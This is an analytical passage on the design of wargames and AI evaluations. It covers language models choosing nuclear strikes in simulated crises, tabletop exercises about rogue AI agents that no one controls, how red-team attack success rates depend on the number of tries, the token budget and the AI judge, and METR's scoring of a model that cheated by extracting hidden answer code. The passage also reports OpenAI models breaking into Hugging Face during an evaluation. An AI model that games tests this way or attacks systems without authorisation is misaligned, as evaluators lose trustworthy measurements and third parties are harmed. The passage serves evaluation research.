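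A more serious problem is that the games with deadlines differed from the open-ended ones in other ways. Payne acknowledges in a footnote that each deadline belongs to a particular scenario, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The scenarios with deadlines have more alarming texts. One warns of an imminent nuclear attack and tells the player that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Another describes a plot to overthrow the government and advises that "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 also faced a different mix of opponents, playing Gemini once in the open-ended games and five times in the games with deadlines.

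The mineral race is better evidence for the effect of a deadline, because its text doesn't mention nuclear weapons or national survival. GPT-5.2 played it twice and used nuclear weapons both times. In one game, it was behind on the last turn, wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", and ordered a tactical nuclear strike that won the game. But the objective is also unusually clear, because whoever holds more territory on turn 15 gets everything, whereas the open-ended scenarios refer to credibility and decline. GPT-5.2 may have responded to the clearer objective as much as to the deadline.

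Payne mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the nuclear-attack scenario played without an enforced deadline. This is the right kind of comparison, but he gives no numbers for it, and the scenario isn't on his list of open-ended games.

A factorial design would separate the effects of scenario, deadline and model pairing. Playing seven scenarios with and without a deadline, using all six pairings of the three models (counting each model against itself), would take 840 games if each combination were played ten times. Human players would need more than two years at one game a day. Although Payne's tournament used language models instead of human players, it was smaller than the CSIS project.

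### Giving a player an objective

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI played both sides of a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. The players set their own goals and wrote their moves freely instead of picking them from a list. Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected nuclear escalation but didn't see it. The players avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson then gave Red some new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations.

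In a third version, Red had an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

The change of objective appears to have had a large effect, but League and Dawson played each version only a few times and don't claim to have explained the result. The article also doesn't make clear whether Red kept its new weapons in the third version. If it did, nobody tested the objective without them. The weapons made no difference when Red had no objective, but they might be essential when it has one, just as the garrison's minefield mattered only when the reinforcements were late.

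Their game differed from Payne's in both the goals and the way players chose their moves, so they can't say which difference made the results calmer. In their third version, as far as the article shows, players were still writing their own moves when they turned to nuclear weapons, so a list of violent actions isn't necessary for escalation.

### Changing only the language

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) removes most of the play from its wargame to isolate one factor. Two countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource. Touchent wrote the first nine rounds himself, so the model makes only one decision, as Alpha's adviser in the tenth and last round. Alpha has nuclear weapons ready, and Beta has none and can't retaliate. Launching them wins the game immediately. In the prompt, Alpha's leaders expect to win, and there is no mention of civilians or morality.

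Touchent tested nine models on three scenarios. In one, Alpha is losing badly; in another, the sides are level; and in the third, Alpha is so far ahead that it will win without a launch. Each model ran each scenario 30 times in each of four languages (English, Japanese, French and Portuguese), for 3,240 decisions in all.

| Model | Level, English | Level, Japanese | Far ahead, English | Far ahead, Japanese | Far ahead, French |
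|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 17% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Japanese made Claude Sonnet launch much less often, except when Alpha was losing, when its launch rate fell only from 97 to 90 per cent. When Alpha was far ahead, French lowered Sonnet's rate to zero but raised Gemini Pro's to 100 per cent. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched most of the time in every language and showed no clear effect of language. The effect of language therefore depends on both the model and the scenario, and a one-at-a-time test on GPT-5.2 would have suggested that language hardly matters.

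Touchent also tested whether the language of the prompt or the language of the reasoning was responsible. In the scenario where Alpha is far ahead, he told Claude Sonnet to write all its analysis in either English or Japanese. He tested each instruction with each prompt language, in a full factorial design.

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
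| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

On average, changing the language of the reasoning lowers the launch rate by about 65 percentage points, and changing the language of the prompt lowers it by about 22. Touchent used another Claude model to translate the prompts, so translation errors might explain part of the prompt's effect. They can't explain the drop from 93 to 37 per cent, because both conditions use the English prompt.

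The table also shows that Claude Sonnet launched 40 per cent of the time in English without the added instruction. Telling it to reason in English, which it would presumably have done anyway, raised the rate to 93 per cent. This 53-point increase is larger than the 40-point drop from translating the whole prompt into Japanese. Touchent suggests that the instruction pushes the model towards deliberate strategic calculation, and he properly compared only conditions that included it. But a launch rate that more than doubles because of one sentence about how to write the answer is weak evidence of how often anybody would launch.

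### Competing explanations and a test

League and Dawson distinguish three explanations for why models escalate. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the training data, which they describe as "heavily skewed toward coercive strategies" and short on writing about de-escalation. Payne points to the models' own dispositions. He suggests that OpenAI's later training, in which human raters reward the answers they prefer, gave GPT-5.2 a reluctance to escalate that a deadline could overcome. League and Dawson suspect that the design of the game causes escalation, especially the objectives it sets.

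None of these explanations fits all the results. Touchent gave every model the same instruction to win, yet when the game was in English and the sides were level, Claude Opus never launched and GPT-5.2 always did. An objective therefore leads to a launch only if the model is disposed to pursue it that way. But League and Dawson's players behaved peacefully until they had an objective, so a disposition to escalate may appear only when something in the game prompts it.

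Touchent's results give some support to the training-data explanation. He proposes that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses on victims, and that a model reasoning in Japanese adopts that focus. But he couldn't inspect the training data, and the Japanese name for Hiroshima appeared only once in 8,646 written explanations. Japan's history also doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet never launched in French, too, when Alpha was far ahead.

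League and Dawson propose testing their explanation with a few hundred games, all using one scenario and one fixed version of one model. Players would either write their own moves or choose from a menu, and either set their own goals or receive them from the game. The invented percentages below show how often players might use nuclear weapons under different explanations.

| Source of the escalation | Own moves, own goals | Own moves, given goal | Menu, own goals | Menu, given goal |
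|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 5% | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| The menu | 5% | 5% | 80% | 80% |
| The goal and the menu together | 5% | 5% | 5% | 80% |
| The model, whatever the game | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

With 100 games in each column, the standard error of the difference between two columns would be at most about 7 percentage points, so these patterns would be easy to tell apart.

The design varies only whether Red has a goal, although the goal's content probably matters too. Red's objective was to settle the dispute on its own terms, and an instruction to prevent a war might have had the opposite effect. Adding a third condition with that instruction would show whether models escalate because they have an objective or because they have an aggressive one.

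The other weakness is that testing a single model can't separate the effects of its training data from those of later training. If the last row were right, researchers would still need to compare versions of a model trained on the same text but given different later training. Rivera and colleagues came close to this by including a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. It escalated more severely than the finished GPT-4, which suggests that later training can restrain a model whatever text it learned from.

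### Whether a model can stand in for a person

Suppose human leaders in some crisis would use nuclear weapons 10 per cent of the time, and a model playing them does so 40 per cent of the time. After 100 games, an analyst would estimate the rate at about 40 per cent, with a standard error of about 5 points. After 10,000 games, the standard error would be about half a point, but the estimate would still be about 30 points too high. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb is on the scale. Using several models shows whether they agree, but they may share a bias if they all learned from much the same text.

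One way to check how well a language model plays a country is to ask people who know that country. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025. ChatGPT played Russia against 15 officers from 12 NATO countries in an Arctic crisis that began after a Russian drilling platform anchored in waters where Norway controls drilling. The model combined armed coastguard ships, legal claims, export bans and staged video footage in ways that the officers recognised as Russian. It never made a nuclear threat. Specialists on Russia found it too rational, with none of the sudden, disproportionate moves they expect from the Kremlin.

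Wolfe attributes this partly to the prompt, which included a penalty for escalation based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. In Payne's game, the more violent action gained territory. The two games used different models and scenarios, so comparing them doesn't test the effect of the scoring rule, but each produced roughly the behaviour that its rules rewarded.

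Wolfe recommends giving the model a profile of the Russian leader, with triggers for humiliation and brinkmanship. This may make for a better game, but if the designers adjust the prompt until the specialists recognise Russia, the specialists' opinion becomes an input, and the game can't serve as independent evidence that Russia is erratic. The profile may also fail to change how the model plays. Lamparth and colleagues found that even extreme descriptions of the players had no significant effect, and in Payne's games, each model kept its own style whether it played the cautious president or the erratic premier. Payne takes this as a sign that the Cold War roles didn't dictate the results. It could equally mean that the models made little use of their role descriptions.

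Researchers can also compare the models' play with history, though models may just repeat what they have read. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation on the board. Nuclear games can't be checked this way because there is no record of leaders fighting a nuclear war.

The most direct method is to compare models with human players, but those players are themselves standing in for real leaders. An expert playing a president knows that nobody will die, and League and Dawson point out that games encourage people to act when real leaders might wait. A model that matched the experts perfectly would have the same bias toward action.

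Sensitivity analysis requires a model to respond as people would when an assumption changes, and matching them in the base case doesn't guarantee this. A model might use nuclear weapons as often as human players when there is no deadline, but far more often than they do when there is one. Conversely, a model that was always too aggressive could still show correctly that deadlines make nuclear use more likely. To check a model's response, researchers would have to run the human game at least twice, with and without the deadline, and compare the change in human play with the change in the model's. They would have to repeat this for every assumption whose effect they wanted to estimate with the model, which would take much of the effort the model was meant to save. Models could instead search thousands of scenarios for assumptions that seem to matter, and human players could then test the few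 most likely to change the decision. This would take less effort, though the search would miss any assumption that affects people's choices but not the models'.

The objection largely disappears when the purpose of the wargame is to study the model. League and Dawson expect future decisions to come from teams of people and AI systems, and want the definition of a wargame to cover any decision-maker, human or not. A defence ministry that plans to consult a model in a crisis needs to know what that model will advise, whether or not a person would agree. But it has to assume that the test resembles the real consultation. The ministry therefore needs to test the exact version it will use, in the languages its staff write in and with the instructions they will give, since a single sentence changed Claude Sonnet's launch rate by 53 points.

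## Tabletop exercises about advanced AI

Tabletop exercises about advanced AI mostly concern systems that nobody has built, so designers can't test them as a ministry could test a language model it plans to consult. The players are people, often officials, and the AI exists only in the scenario. The designers therefore have to decide what it can do, who owns it and whether anybody controls it.

### How the exercises run

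RAND calls its series of tabletop exercises "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at every intellectual task, though researchers disagree about the definition. RAND had earlier used the same format, in exercises called "The Day After", to study nuclear proliferation and then information warfare. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes six runs of one such exercise in "evolving versions". Rich Girven, who works on the AGI series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year.

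*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour session in which 10 to 16 people, without preparation, play the senior officials who advise the US President in a security crisis. An expert briefs them, and a facilitator leads a discussion of what to recommend. A second briefing then describes how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse. The designers write the scenario in advance, so the players' first recommendations don't change what happens next, which makes the session a discussion rather than a wargame by Rubel's standard.

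RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times in 2025. In it, a cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that the attackers were AI agents that no human controls. The agents are spreading around the world and taking over factories, and they don't communicate.

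*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of a scenario in which American intelligence agencies learn that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims to have reached AGI already and asks for government support.

RAND Europe used the same format with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes one session each for officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France. Fifteen to 20 of them played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented model from a developer the government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the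 second turn, a competitor appeared with an equally capable model that had few safety restrictions and was open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run it.

Intelligence Rising is closer to a wargame, because the players' moves have consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. In each two-year turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to pursue along a "technology tree", a chart of which advances make others possible. Teams can keep their choices secret. A facilitator decides the results, often with dice. If a team develops "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, another roll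 helps decide whether the system is safe.

### What each scenario supplies

| Premise | Robot Insurgency | Two Moonshots | European exercises | Intelligence Rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast AI improves | Dangerous agents appear within 12 to 18 months | China aims for AGI in 12 months, and a US company claims to have it | A dangerous model already exists, and an equal soon follows | Faster than the designers expected in reality |
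| Who is behind an attack | Unknown, then rogue agents | No attack | Criminals | Teams can act in secret, and others may find out |
| Who holds the leading system | Nobody controls the agents | A US company, if its claim is true | A state-backed developer, then anyone | Teams compete for it |
| Whether the AI is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend | No | Left open | Not at issue, because criminals misuse it | Partly up to dice, after the teams' safety research |

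RAND made few deliberate changes between runs of the Robot Insurgency. Smith and colleagues mention small ones meant to sharpen the discussion but don't list them. The groups varied much more than the script. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, including all 11 players in the fourth run. Nine of the 12 players in the third run were junior analysts. In the first turn, the players had to judge who was responsible, and in the second, what the agents wanted. No group played a version in which China turned out to be responsible or the agents made demands. Every group also assumed that politics and the country's weak points were much as they were in 2025.

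The second turn is a kind of excursion, since the same players face the crisis again with one premise changed. But the attack also becomes much worse between the turns, so any change in the players' advice could come from either the new culprit or the greater danger. The European exercises have a similar problem, because officials in all three countries faced the open-weight model only after spending a turn on FlowGPT.

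Two Moonshots lets the players decide more for themselves, including whether to believe the American company. Players who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. The assumed length of the advantage therefore seems to affect players' decisions. However, the players chose their own beliefs, and someone who already wanted to confront China may have adopted the belief that justified it. RAND could test this by telling three groups that the advantage would last for decades and three others that it would disappear within months.

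In Intelligence Rising, the core rules stayed the same through all 43 games, though facilitators interpreted them differently. The teams' play determined who spied on whom, who signed treaties and who reached the most advanced AI first, but the technology tree was fixed. Its designers made progress faster than their own median estimates, to show players that AI might advance faster than they expected and to keep the geopolitics familiar. They later judged the pace surprisingly realistic, but they report no games with a slower tree that could show how much the results depended on this assumption.

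### Findings from the players and findings from the rules

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the recurring events of their games beside the related rules, which makes it easier to see what the players contributed.

| Reported finding | What the rules supplied | What the players did |
|---|---|---|
| Governments react too slowly | New AI products create problems, and governments get two policy actions every two years | Some worried about misinformation while companies were close to transformative AI |
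| Nationalising AI companies is easier in China | The US team has to pass extra checks | Chinese officials and companies worked as one team without instructions to do so |
| US elections disrupt long-term plans | An election every second turn, decided partly by dice | New presidents often dropped the previous strategy |
| Losing Taiwan's chips slows AI but doesn't stop it | The facilitator decides how much research capacity is lost | Some Chinese teams blockaded or invaded Taiwan |
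| Companies don't delay a system over safety | The victory conditions encourage a race | No team delayed, though facilitators offered the choice in almost all games |

The refusal to delay is the most interesting result, because many players already knew about the risks. At least 39 of the games included people with expert knowledge of AI. But teams usually faced the choice near the end of the game, when waiting could lose them the chance to win. GPT-5.2 faced a similar incentive on the last turn of Payne's mineral race, when it launched a nuclear strike. Some teams in Intelligence Rising agreed to pause before anyone had reached the most advanced AI, and those games often went better. If play continued for several turns after the first system was ready, designers could see whether teams still refused to wait.

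The finding about slow governments may also depend on the rules. In 2023, the designers introduced a "policy tree", which organises ideas for governing AI, but they excluded games that used it from the analysis. This keeps the 43 games comparable, but those excluded could show whether officials lacked ideas or only needed a list of options.

Some results depend on how players imagine a role. The facilitators grew more accepting of China winning the race, partly because players on the Chinese government team tended to prioritize safe AI. Most players came from Europe and North America, and the facilitators noticed that many felt less comfortable playing Chinese leaders. The games are therefore better evidence of how Western players picture the Chinese government than of what it would do.

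The scenario shaped what RAND's players asked for, even though they had no formal rules to exploit. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The 119 participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which was almost inevitable after an hour or two in an imaginary pandemic. Their debate over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them is more informative, because the scenario didn't settle it.

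Likewise, the Robot Insurgency players wanted better ways to trace a cyberattack because the designers had hidden the attacker. The players themselves judged that the best responses to different attackers were incompatible, but they also identified some steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as strengthening cyberdefences and isolating data centres that might be infected.

All four groups proposed large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments once they knew about the rogue agents. Only one pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the communications networks needed for that coordination. The scenario implied this problem without stating it, and most groups seem to have assumed that the networks would still be usable.

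The European officials wanted independent experts to evaluate AI models, after a scenario in which ministers had to rely on the developer's account of its own product. The UK AI Security Institute, which evaluates models, helped to develop the exercises. Its involvement doesn't make the recommendation wrong, but running a version of the scenario in which ministers could get an independent assessment would show whether having one changed their decisions. The officials also saw public funding as a way to make developers share information. That works for a company like FlowGPT's developer, but not for one that takes no public money.

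### A back channel to China

One recommendation from the Robot Insurgency exercises was to set up, before a crisis, a back channel with China for discussing rogue AI. Players in all four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against the agents. This advice depends most directly on the second briefing, which establishes that nobody controls the agents. Since they are spreading worldwide, China is also in danger and has a reason to help.

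The briefing could instead have confirmed that China launched the attack. The players said in the first turn that this would be an act of war and would call for a forceful response, including steps to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They thought it would be very difficult to do that while working closely with China against a rogue agent. Whether the United States should cooperate with China during the crisis therefore depends on the premise that nobody controls the agents.

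The recommendation to set up a back channel to Beijing beforehand would probably still hold if China were the attacker, but advice to rely on it might not. A direct line could still help to prevent escalation, and creating one would cost little compared with the damage in the scenario. American officials would have to be careful about trusting it, though, because an attacker could use the line to claim that its agents had escaped.

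If the channel runs over ordinary networks, the agents that make it necessary could also cut it off or impersonate the people at either end. RAND could test this by telling players halfway through the second turn that their messages to Beijing may be forged. RAND would then probably make a more specific recommendation, for a line that doesn't depend on those networks and a way to confirm who is speaking.

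### What the designers say about their limits

Smith and colleagues call their results an initial view and say the list of capabilities is not exhaustive. RAND analysts chose the key issues from their observations and notes, so another team might have picked different ones. For future runs, they suggest giving players a way to identify the attacker quickly, or changing the scenario to include better-protected infrastructure. Both would be useful excursions because they would show whether the capabilities players requested helped them.

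The limits of Intelligence Rising are more serious, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge them openly. The three facilitators helped to design the game, ran it, and wrote the paper with one other researcher. They regularly exchanged lessons, so their impressions aren't independent. They completed a record form for only 17 of the 43 games (40 per cent) and had to rely heavily on memory for many of the others. Readers therefore can't convert the paper's "often" and "usually" into reliable rates. The game also gives start-ups no role in the main story, although according to the paper they lead much of the real innovation.

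The paper describes Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching game. Its designers would like other teams to build and run their own games. Games designed by people with different views about AI would help show which results come from the subject and which from these particular designers.

### Whether the subject is too speculative

A sceptic might argue that these exercises aren't worth analysing. The Taiwan game's designers could check their missile tables against past battles, but nobody has a record of how rogue agents behave once they control factories. Playing many versions of an AI exercise wouldn't supply the missing facts, and its designers would still have to guess which versions were plausible.

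The sceptic is right that games like these can't show how probable an outcome is. Gruetzemacher and colleagues find it unacceptable that humanity's survival in their games nearly always depends on dice rolls, but this is partly because they chose to represent the uncertainty with dice.

Girven replies that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness", and that exercises can help officials test their assumptions. Smith and colleagues expect the US government to make much of its AGI policy in response to crises, because it can't foresee the effects of AGI well enough to deal with most of them in advance. If so, officials will have to decide quickly, and an exercise can show them which questions they would need to answer first.

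Some of the premises have also become less speculative. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, so unauthorised attacks by AI agents do happen. Designers can now check parts of their scenario against a real case, though the incident doesn't make the rest of the Robot Insurgency likely.

The argument from preparedness also needs evidence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe their game changed players' beliefs, but they base this on facilitators' impressions and leave a more rigorous study for later. A change in belief is an improvement only if the new belief is more accurate. Players who come to expect very fast progress because a game's technology tree is deliberately fast may prepare for the wrong future, as British officials did when they rehearsed for influenza.

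RAND's use of nine scenarios offers some protection against this, but the scenarios differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which premise changed the players' advice. RAND has also begun to examine what businesses and civil society could do about the risks, in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), which draws partly on five tabletop exercises.

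The case for exposing premises is stronger, because it holds even if the scenario never happens. In the exercises, advice about a cyberattack depended on who launched it, and most groups overlooked the communications problem. Designers could learn more by varying those two premises together. They would need four versions, with either China or rogue agents responsible and communications either working or compromised. Five groups for each version would be enough to reveal a large difference in how many groups recommended cooperating with China, provided RAND assigned the groups at random. With about 12 players in each group, the 20 sessions would take roughly 500 player-hours, about a third of what the series used in its first year.

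## Assumptions about attackers and scoring in AI red-team exercises

The designers of an AI red-team exercise have a real model to test, unlike the designers of a tabletop exercise about advanced AI, but they must imagine the people who will attack it. They decide what these attackers want, how many tries they get, how much they can spend and what counts as a success. The result is usually an attack success rate, which each of these decisions can change considerably even if the model stays the same.

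### What a threat model contains

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, divide a threat model into three parts. The success criteria define which responses count as harmful. The goal distribution describes what attackers ask for and how often they ask for each thing. The conditions cover everything else about the attack, such as the attacker's knowledge, access and resources. In symbols, the threat model is

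M = (s, D, C)

where s is a rule that gives 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, D is the distribution of goals and C is the set of conditions.

Testers can't apply s perfectly, so they use a judge, which may be a person or a program, in place of the success criteria. They also don't know D, so they use a list of requests in place of the goals. They must then also assume that the judge decides as an expert would and that the list resembles what real attackers want.

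The second assumption failed in a large study by Junjie Chu and colleagues, who wrote 160 requests meant to break the big AI companies' usage rules. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the requests break no reasonable version of those rules, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering the ten requests about politics would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, might violate it in seven and clearly wouldn't in two. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate of over 80 per cent in that category and taken it as a sign that the models ignored the policy, but helpful answers to harmless questions would also have raised the rate.

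### Comparing two success rates

A red team that only wants an example of a failure to fix can ignore most of these assumptions, because one success is enough. For claims that one model is safer than another, Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make the comparison meaningful. The two attack success rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and the requests and the judge must measure those quantities accurately. Medical researchers wouldn't compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, but red-team researchers have made comparisons much like that.

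One attack method achieved 89 per cent of its goals, according to its inventors, compared with 31 per cent for an established method. The new method collected 392 responses for each goal and sent the most promising one to the judge, while the established method got only one response. Even if each response had only a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98 per cent of the time, so the figures can't show which method is better.

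Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how well repetition alone works. They sent each of Chu's 160 requests, unaltered, to an older Llama model 50 times, in one configuration. At least one response succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. The best of the 17 methods in Chu's study had scored 88 per cent on the same model, though with a different judge. Some of the success that researchers attribute to an attack method may therefore come from the number of tries.

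### How many tries the attacker gets

If each try has a probability p of success and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p at 2 per cent and K at 50, this comes to 64 per cent. But 2 per cent is often an average over many goals, and the result depends on how the chance of success varies between them. Suppose half the goals have a 4 per cent chance per try and the other half have none. The average is still 2 per cent, but after 50 tries the attacker has achieved 87 per cent of the first half and none of the second, or 44 per cent overall.

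| Tries per goal | Every goal has a 2% chance | Half have 4%, half have none | One goal in 50 always works, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% | 2% |
| 500 | Nearly 100% | 50% | 2% |

A tester who tries each goal once gets 2 per cent in all three cases and can't tell them apart. For a company facing persistent attackers, the first chatbot is nearly defenceless, while the third has a few specific, fixable faults. Testers can distinguish the cases by repeating each request many times and recording every try. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that analysts often can't correct a poor comparison afterwards because the records aren't detailed enough.

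Treating attempts as independent is also an assumption. An attacker who learns from each refusal should succeed more often than the formula predicts, and one whose account the company locks will succeed less often. But a company can lock accounts only while the model runs on its own computers, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try as often as they like.

### The attacker's computing budget

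Some red-team tests measure what a model could do for an attacker, such as breaking into a practice computer network. The testers have to decide how much computing the model may use, and they usually set this as a limit on tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. If the model fails, it may lack the skill, or it may have run out of tokens.

In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined limits on token budgets with the security company Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that evaluators limit the budget to keep tests affordable and comparable, and so implicitly assume that a larger budget would make little difference. This was reasonable for older models, which soon got stuck. Newer models kept solving tasks as the budget grew, and about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million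 tokens. At the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. An evaluator who sets a much lower limit is in effect assuming that an attacker won't spend $10 on an attempt.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports later results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. On one practice network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test with a limit of 10 million would have recorded all of them as incapable.

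The problem remains even when every model gets the same token budget, because newer models make better use of a large one. This interaction between model and budget affects estimates of progress. Among models from the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the higher budget and 67 to 91 days at the lower. A government that used the lower budget to decide how soon it needed better cyberdefences would overestimate how much time it had.

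More computing doesn't always help. AISI found that on a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. The gains seem largest where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it crashes. An evaluator can plot the success rate against the computing budget. If the rate is still rising at the limit, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

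*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks. It deliberately uses simple techniques that would work on any task, so a determined attacker who tailored the tools to one target might do better. The paper also notes that results at large budgets show what well-funded attackers could do, while results at small budgets show what almost anybody could do. In the cyber tests, the model learned whether it had succeeded. This suits an attacker who can see that a break-in has worked, but the results may overstate what an attacker who can't see this could do.

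Evaluators with limited budgets need a basis for deciding when to stop. Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success, the total cost of all tries divided by the number that worked. If 100 tries at $10 each produce five successes, each success costs $200. This figure usually falls as the token budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible limit for an attacker who cares about cost, but a foreign intelligence service might spend well beyond it.

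### Three ways to score a cheat

The success criteria can matter even more than the budget. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. METR measures models by their 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same tools. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

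| How METR counts a cheat | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model couldn't have solved the task honestly |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model's honest tries show how it would have done on the rest |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given | A cheat is as good as a solution |

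The middle rule gives the least certain answer because cheating was common on some of the long tasks that are most useful for estimating the horizon, and throwing out those attempts left several of these tasks with no data. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

The scoring rule also affects how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that with a time horizon of 11.3 hours, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6, though METR doesn't consider its own tasks reliable for horizons that long.

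Whether to count a cheat as a failure or a success depends on what the task represents. A company that wants dependable software has good reason to count it as a failure. If the task represents breaking into a protected system, an unplanned way in is a success, because a real attacker could use it too. METR's tasks measure general software ability, so its usual rule of counting cheats as failures is defensible. But that rule probably underestimates a model that took shortcuts on some tasks it could have solved honestly.

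METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. The scoring rule therefore changed the result enormously but didn't change METR's conclusion. That conclusion assumes that OpenAI's scores are sound and that this model hasn't departed from the trend. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says the review didn't alter its conclusions.

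METR suspects that the wording of a task affects how often models cheat, so evaluators could run the same tasks with a plainer warning against cheating. A separate problem is whether a model would behave the same way if it didn't suspect it was being tested.

### AI judges

Large red-team exercises produce too many responses for people to read, so another AI usually decides which attacks succeeded. The error this introduces is easy to calculate. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate will on average be

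TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge that seems unbiased can distort a comparison between two models. In their example, attacks on each model succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the responses from each, but the mix of errors differs. For the first model, the judge recognises 76 per cent of successes and wrongly counts 16 per cent of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46 per cent. For the second, those figures are 90 and 30 per cent, and the measured rate is 60 per cent, so the second model looks less safe only because of the judge's errors.

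False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose the true rate is 2 per cent for the chatbot in the audit example, which had a limit of 5 per cent. A judge that recognises 90 per cent of successes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of failures will report 6.7 per cent, so the chatbot fails. An analyst who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

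This gives 0.017/0.85, or 2 per cent. But the correction is sensitive to the error rates. If the analyst believes the judge wrongly flags 4 per cent of failures instead of 5, the estimate rises to 3.1 per cent.

Changing the judge that scores attacks has reversed the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based program scored attacks as succeeding 24 per cent of the time on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64 per cent on Haiku and 36 per cent on Sonnet. They recommend that researchers report a judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack method. Researchers would first have to agree on what counts as a success, because they can't measure accuracy without a correct answer to compare with.

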